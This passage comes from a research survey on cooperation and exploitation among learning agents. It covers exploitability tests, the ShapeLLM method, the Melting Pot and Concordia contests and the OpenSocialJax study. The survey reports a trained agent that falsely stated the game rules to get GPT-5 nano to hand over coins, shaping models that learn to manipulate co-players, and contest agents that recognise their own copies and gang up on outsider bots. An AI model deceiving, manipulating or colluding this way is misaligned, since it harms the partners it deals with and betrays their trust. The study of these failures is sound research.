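To measure exploitability, Piche and colleagues froze a model and trained a new agent against it with ordinary GRPO. They began with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI with no special training for Trust-and-Split. The new agent, based on Qwen-2.5-7B, did badly at first. After about 150 training steps it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The new agent sometimes misstated which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the false claim and let the agent take the coins.

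The researchers did only one run because access to GPT-5 nano was too expensive for more, and they set the model to use little reasoning. The result shows that such exploitation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether it would work against a stronger model.

By contrast, new agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate and could not earn more than cooperation brings. The exploiter's score in Trust-and-Split is a rather insensitive measure of exploitation, since even a completely gullible partner would raise it only from 50 to 55. The new agents' cooperation is better evidence that the frozen models resist exploitation, because it suggests that greed lowered the new agents' scores overall.

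This test covered only the six models that had learned the best plan, so it is unknown whether the other two can be exploited. All the exploiters used the same training algorithm, and a wider search might find a weakness, as a genetic algorithm did with LOLA. Piche and colleagues judged the models' resistance to unusual messages only by talking to them informally. The method also needs independent checks, because attempts to reproduce both Advantage Alignment and LOQA for the DUOS tournament failed.

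### ShapeLLM: describing the past in words

Garcia Segura and colleagues used another kind of partner and got a different result. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts Shaper to language models by putting the memory of a co-player in the prompt.

Before each move, the shaping model's prompt contains the rules, the result of the last round and a count of all earlier results with this co-player. In the IPD, the count might be "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The last result and the counts replace the history and context that Shaper stores. The prompt stays about the same length however many rounds the players have completed, but the counts don't preserve the order of the results.

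The shaping model and its co-player are both copies of Gemma 2 2B, and each answers with a single letter. They play a series of five consecutive games, each lasting 20 rounds, and five such series run in parallel. The co-player is a naive learner that sees only the most recent round. It updates its weights after each game, while the shaping model updates its weights only after the whole series.

The researchers trained pairs in five repeated games. The table gives average points per round after training:

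| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping model | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the IPD, exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, so the shaping model came close to the highest possible score. During training, it first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The shaping model had to encourage co-players for longer if they were more inclined to defect at the start, but it eventually exploited them just as thoroughly.

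In Stag Hunt, the same method helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaping model learned to hunt stags. The shaping model could not gain by exploiting its co-player, because hunting stags together already gave it the highest possible score.

For the last game, the researchers raised the shaping model's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the co-player's payoffs unchanged. The co-player could still gain by defecting, but learned to cooperate. They also considered rewarding the shaping model with the sum of both players' points, but that would have made cooperation its best move whatever the co-player did, so the co-player could simply have defected. To secure cooperation, a shaping model also needs an incentive to get its co-player to cooperate.

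Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information alone explained these results. They gave one of two naive learners the counts from the current game, and the pair still ended in mutual defection in the IPD. They also changed the wording of the prompt. When the payoffs appeared as a table, the shaping model's score in the IPD fell to 3.50 and its co-player's rose to 0.53. The wording therefore affected the amount of exploitation but didn't prevent it.

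In the final tests, each shaping model played the co-player it had trained with, so the results don't show whether it could shape an unfamiliar one. The players also couldn't talk to each other. Piche and colleagues' models could talk in Trust-and-Split, but each could send only one short message about coins, whereas the Concordia contest had open-ended conversations.

Together, ShapeLLM and Advantage Alignment reproduce in language models the contrast M-FOS showed between training with naive learners and training with other shapers. Knowledge from human writing changes how a model behaves at the start of training, but in these experiments the rewards and training partners determined its final behavior.

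### Cooperation outside the games

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported language-model agents outside such games giving up their own chance of success for the sake of a group. This resembles learned reciprocity, but it could have other causes. A reciprocating agent helps because it learned in training that others will return the favour. An agent that shares the group's goal, as copies of one model may well do, could help because another member's success serves that goal just as well as its own. An agent might also be following an instruction to put the team first. All these agents behave alike as long as every member does its part, so researchers would have to change the situation to tell them apart, for instance by removing the instruction, giving the agents conflicting goals or bringing in a partner that never helps. Piche and colleagues could identify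 tit-for-tat because they had set the rewards themselves and could see how their models responded to a defector.

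## Tests with unfamiliar partners: the Melting Pot and Concordia contests

Most of the agents described so far interacted only with copies of themselves, agents from the same training run or one familiar kind of learner. In two public contests, teams submitted finished agents, which the organisers tested with partners the agents had never encountered. The 2023 Melting Pot contest was for agents that move around simulated worlds, and the 2024 Concordia contest was for language-model agents that talk to each other.

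### A familiar world with unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the test suite behind the first contest. The suite separates the physical world, with its map, objects and rules, from the other agents in it. Researchers can train their agents in that world by any method and for as long as they like, but the other agents, called the background population, stay hidden until the test. If agents that did well in training then do badly, the cause should be their new partners, since the surroundings are the same.

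A scenario combines a world with a particular background population. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, so the test shows whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the habits of the group they join. The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 worlds and more than 250 scenarios.

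The background players, or bots, are mostly neural networks that the designers trained to behave in a particular way, such as always cleaning a river. For more complicated bots, such as one that cleans only while others do, a short script switches between several trained behaviours. The bots can react to what happens in a game, but they don't learn from it.

The game Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, shows why agents that score well in self-play may still do badly with new partners. Suppose seven agents have trained together and divided the work, so that two always clean and five always eat. Apples grow fastest with two cleaners, so this group does very well. In one scenario, four of the agents join three bots that never clean. If the organisers draw the four at random and can draw the same agent more than once, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26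 per cent. In those games the apples stop growing and everyone runs out of food. In another 42 per cent of games there is only one cleaner. This weakness doesn't show up in self-play because both cleaners are always present.

Other Clean Up scenarios call for quite different behaviour:

| Bots | Number of tested agents | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Four that always clean | 3 | Eat, and leave the cleaning to the bots |
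| Three that never clean | 4 | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them |
| Four that clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | 3 | Clean while the bots are eating |
| One that cleans only while at least two others do | 6 | Keep two agents cleaning so that the bot joins in |

No fixed strategy suits all four groups of bots, so a good agent has to respond to what its partners are doing. In the first scenario, though, the agent that lets others do all the work scores best.

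### Early results

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, for a billion steps in each world. Some agents learned from their own reward and others from the average reward of the group. Agents trained on their own reward did better overall, but in Clean Up only the agents with a shared reward clearly beat random play. Shared rewards also worked best in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. In several other games, including one about cooking together, all the agents scored close to random play.

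These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the scoring method still matters. The researchers rescaled the rewards in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was usually an agent that moved at random, and the best was usually an exploiter, which had trained directly on the test scenario.

Rescaling can give high scores to agents that haven't learned to cooperate. In Coins, which resembles Coin Game, random play loses a huge number of points. If random play scored −100, mutual defection 0 and the best agent 10, agents that always defected would get a rescaled score of 100/110, or 0.91. All the trained agents scored well in Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. A high rescaled score is also hard to interpret in the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, because even the exploiter did no better than random play.

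### The Melting Pot contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report what happened when the organisers opened the test to the public. They chose four worlds:

- Clean Up, with seven players.
- A berry-planting game for sixteen players, much like the one in which Vinitsky and colleagues' agents settled on a colour.
- A prisoner's dilemma arena for eight players, similar to IPD in the Matrix.
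- Territory, where nine players claim walls and can permanently eliminate each other.

Teams first worked with 22 public scenarios. For the next ten days, they could submit agents for testing on 12 hidden scenarios and revise the agents after seeing their scores. The final test used 51 hidden scenarios, including those 12, so teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of it, though they never saw the hidden bots.

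In the final round, 23 teams each entered up to three agent populations. The organisers ran most entries for 80 episodes per scenario and eight weaker ones for 20. They rescaled the scores so that the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0 scored 1, and eight teams scored above 1.

The winning team used no machine learning. It wrote separate rules for each world and adjusted them based on how its agents scored. In Clean Up, its agents began by lining up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the river became cleaners. A cleaner left to eat apples if it had seen no pollution for 20 steps, or if it had recently seen enough other players in the water. These rules made the cleaners respond to unfamiliar partners, since they stayed if the bots didn't clean and left if the bots did. But the designers had worked out this response in advance, and it was useless in any other game.

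The rules also helped the agents recognise each other. At the start of Territory, each agent performed a fixed sequence of turns and shots. It took any neighbour that didn't do the same for an outsider and attacked it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a game in which two tested agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory peacefully. In a Clean Up game, the tested agents lined up to identify each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then spent their time eating. Another leading team planned for its agents to recognise each other in the berry game by turning blue, but it had confused the codes for red and blue and did badly in that game.

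Teams with high scores often left the bots with low rewards, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. The two top teams owed their rank to high scores in a few worlds and did very badly in others. The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between their own side and the bots, and had not considered agents with hand-written rules. They concluded that a future contest should rank teams separately in each world, use more varied scenarios, and measure how well the other players do.

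### What the winners were good at

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the entries' abilities from their contest scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. An entry that scores lower whenever a scenario requires reciprocity is probably bad at it.

Each of the 16 labels was either present or absent in a scenario. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels, which applied to exactly the same scenarios, and every label that was not associated with lower scores. The seven that remained were reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, time pressure, being a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

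For each entry, the model estimates seven abilities and a "base chance", all between 0 and 1. The predicted score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each label. Each factor is the matching ability if the label applies to the scenario, and the base chance otherwise. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

Here is how this works for one of the winning team's entries and one from another team:

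| | Winning team | Another team |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.808 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.633 |
| Predicted score if no label applies | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.808⁷ = 0.22 |
| Predicted score if only reciprocity applies | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 | 0.808⁶ × 0.633 = 0.18 |

The winning entry is ahead when a scenario makes none of the seven demands, but falls behind when a scenario demands reciprocity. More widely, Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. The researchers suggest that several leading teams, including some with trained agents, had specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. But a high base chance could also just mean that an agent was good at navigating and collecting rewards.

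An "ability" in this model is also only a summary of scores. The winning team's hand-written rules had the highest estimated ability of any team at being a visitor, at 0.97 or more. The rules earned high rewards among strangers partly because the designers knew the game, and the model can't distinguish the effect of that knowledge from skill at learning a group's customs.

The model predicted most entries' scores better than using each entry's average, but for several entries the labels explained very little. Tešić and colleagues therefore drew conclusions only from entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores (R² above 0.25). Two machine-learning methods, XGBoost and tabPFN, were slightly more accurate but don't produce ability profiles. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier analysed eight entries using the names of the worlds and four labels. They reported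 an average squared error of 0.025 for an ability model, 0.012 for XGBoost and 0.042 for predictions based on the average alone.

These figures show how well the models predict further episodes of the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's scores into blocks of five episodes and tested the model on a fifth of the blocks, so nearly every scenario appeared in both training and testing. Predicting scores in a new scenario would be harder.

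Tešić and colleagues also warn that some labels apply to only a handful of scenarios, which makes estimates of the matching abilities uncertain. They did not account for differences between the four worlds, although an agent might reciprocate in one world but not another. Because they kept only labels associated with lower scores, the finding that these demands make scenarios harder is partly a result of how they chose the labels.

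### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest was for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and results. In Concordia, players write in ordinary language what they want to say or do. Another language model acts as the game master and decides what happens, much as in a tabletop role-playing game.

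There were five kinds of scenario. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each with the skills they expected it to need:

| Scenario | Situation | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages under threat from raiders try to form an alliance | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking and earning a wage | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
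| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to choose the same pub | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |

All the agents used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a richer team couldn't win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote only the code around the model, which determined what the agent remembered, which questions the model was prompted with and how the agent chose an action. The final test used 14 new scenarios, with different times, places, partners and numbers of players. As in Melting Pot, agents played both as residents and as visitors.

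Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Their average score was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The agents averaged more than half of the possible score in several scenarios, and almost 90 per cent in one, but did poorly in most. Only five agents did significantly better than the contest's baseline, a simple "rational agent".

The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. An agent's rating rises when it does better than another agent, and rises more if that agent has a high rating. In the first round, the ratings ran from 1412 to 1588, with the baseline at 1477. The top agent's lead over the baseline was modest. On the usual Elo scale, it would be expected to beat the baseline about 65 per cent of the time.

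Five leading agents and the baseline then played each other in a final round. The ratings in the two rounds are not directly comparable, but the order is:

| Agent | First round | Final round | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | Look for common ground among the others without forgetting one's own profit |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | Work out how the world and the other players behave, then reason like a trusted adviser |
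| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 | Rate the possible loss from each action and choose the smallest |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | Consider each player's state of mind and avoid risk |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | Reference agent |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 | Choose one of several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents |

MegaMind fell from first place to last in the final. The size of the drop depends partly on the ranking method, since three other methods put it fourth, but all four methods agreed on the top three. A high score with the organisers' partners was therefore a poor predictor of how an agent would do with other strong entries.

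It is harder to say which designs transferred. The winner considered both common interests and its own profit, but the third- and fourth-placed agents both tried to avoid losses and their results were quite different. Two agents that tried to detect copies of themselves or other colluders finished the first round below the baseline, although recognising copies had worked well in Melting Pot. Smith and colleagues did not test the agents with parts of their code removed, so a design's success could have come from its main idea, the wording of its prompts or chance. Several teams also said their agents had done much better in the public scenarios than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to the public scenarios.

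### Why bargaining was easier than persuading

Smith and colleagues found that agents had some success at negotiation but struggled with tasks that required persuading others or enforcing norms. A likely reason is that these tasks depend on more people. A merchant needs only one buyer to agree, and a good deal benefits both, but a worker organising a strike must convince several colleagues, each of whom earns a wage by staying at work. An agent that persuades each person with a probability of 0.7 will make 70 per cent of its sales, but a strike that needs four colleagues will succeed only 24 per cent of the time. Enforcing a norm also creates a second-order free-rider problem, because each agent would rather leave enforcement to others.

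The language model's limits probably made this worse. Teams reported that their agents often lost sight of their goals, failed to understand what others wanted, or said one thing and did another, so a promise to join a strike, for example, might not be kept.

The contest results don't show how much each skill mattered. The organisers estimated that each of five requirements lowered the average score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the effect of a skill is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios that needed it. Every kind of scenario except Haggling needed persuasion, so an agent that was good at Haggling for any reason would look bad at persuasion. Only Pub Coordination needed coordination, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

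Judging the conversations is no simpler, because a friendly tone can keep a language model from noticing a bad deal. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise how agents behaved, and it praised one apple seller for adaptability and cooperative intent. By the seller's own account, the apples had cost two coins each, but the seller offered them for one and a half coins and then for one and a quarter.

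### Newer models with rules they have to discover

The Concordia agents ran on a small model from 2024. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Unlike the Concordia agents, these agents can't talk to each other. They also have to work out the rules of the world, which change from one episode to the next, a challenge that neither contest included.

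The two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, each have five agents. In OpenCleanup, the agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of pollution, with more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, they share an orchard where apples grow back faster if more are left on nearby trees. The apples' value and speed of regrowth also depend on their colour and ripeness in ways the agents must discover. An episode consists of five trials with the same map and rules. After each trial, every agent writes a short list of lessons for the next, so it can learn how the world works and how the other agents behave.

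Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Yet in OpenCleanup, fewer agents did most of the cleaning over time in nearly every team. Guo and colleagues measured this by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of the agents' shares of the work. Five equal shares give 5 cleaners, while one agent doing 60 per cent and four doing 10 per cent each give 2.5. The agents' notes show why the number fell. For example, one agent decided that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested.

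In OpenHarvest, every team eventually depleted the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going the longest because its agents worked out that it was worth waiting for apples to grow back. But from the third trial on, most of these agents, all copies of the same model, concluded that the others would take any apples they left, and the orchard ran out sooner.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models together. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did more and more of the cleaning, although it detected that some of the others had almost stopped. Its reward fell far below what it had earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The group collected more apples than any team of copies except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did in the other models' teams.

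These models adapted to their partners in both games, but usually by cooperating less. An agent that learns quickly will soon find that it can exploit others, or that its own restraint is pointless. The study covers only three sets of rules per game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than this general pattern.

### What a better test would vary

The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the Concordia contest, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. Melting Pot's main score counts only the tested agents' own rewards. Suppose four tested agents earn 20 points each and leave three bots with 2 each, while four others earn 18 each and leave the bots with 12 each. The first group wins the contest by 20 to 18 per agent, but the second produces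 108 points in total instead of 86. Reporting the bots' rewards as well would show this difference. Concordia's organisers address the problem by choosing scenarios where an agent should do well only by finding mutual gains, so how well the score measures cooperation depends on their choice of scenarios.

Even a high total score doesn't show why an agent cooperated. Changing only its partner could help show this. In Clean Up, an agent might play one game with a bot that always cleans and the next with a bot that cleans only when others do. An agent that cleans equally in both games is following a habit. If it cleans only with the second bot, it is responding to the incentive, though it might have learned this response in training or received it from a designer. Changing the rules as well, as OpenSocialJax does, would make a ready-made response less useful.

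A test could also make it harder for agents to recognise copies of themselves. Random starting positions would disrupt a trick like lining up along a wall, but agents could still signal to each other by moving. It is safer to place a single tested agent among strangers, so that it has no copies to find, and to report results from groups with copies separately.

The partners need to be more varied. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for instance, still uses *Melting Pot*'s bots, testing agents with three of them in a two-player mining game. Three partners are too few to show that an agent can cooperate with strangers in general. Agents trained by other research groups would add variety, and training new agents to exploit each finished agent would measure how exploitable it is.

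For meta-learned cooperation, the test should also last long enough for the agent to learn about its partner. The agent could play several games with the same stranger. Comparing its results with and without memory of earlier games, as Khan and colleagues did with Shaper, would show whether it had learned anything about that partner. Some partners should also learn, at different speeds and by different methods, because a test using only bots that never learn can't show whether the agent shapes what others learn. Pairing the learning partners with someone new afterwards would show whether they had learned to reciprocate or only to give in.
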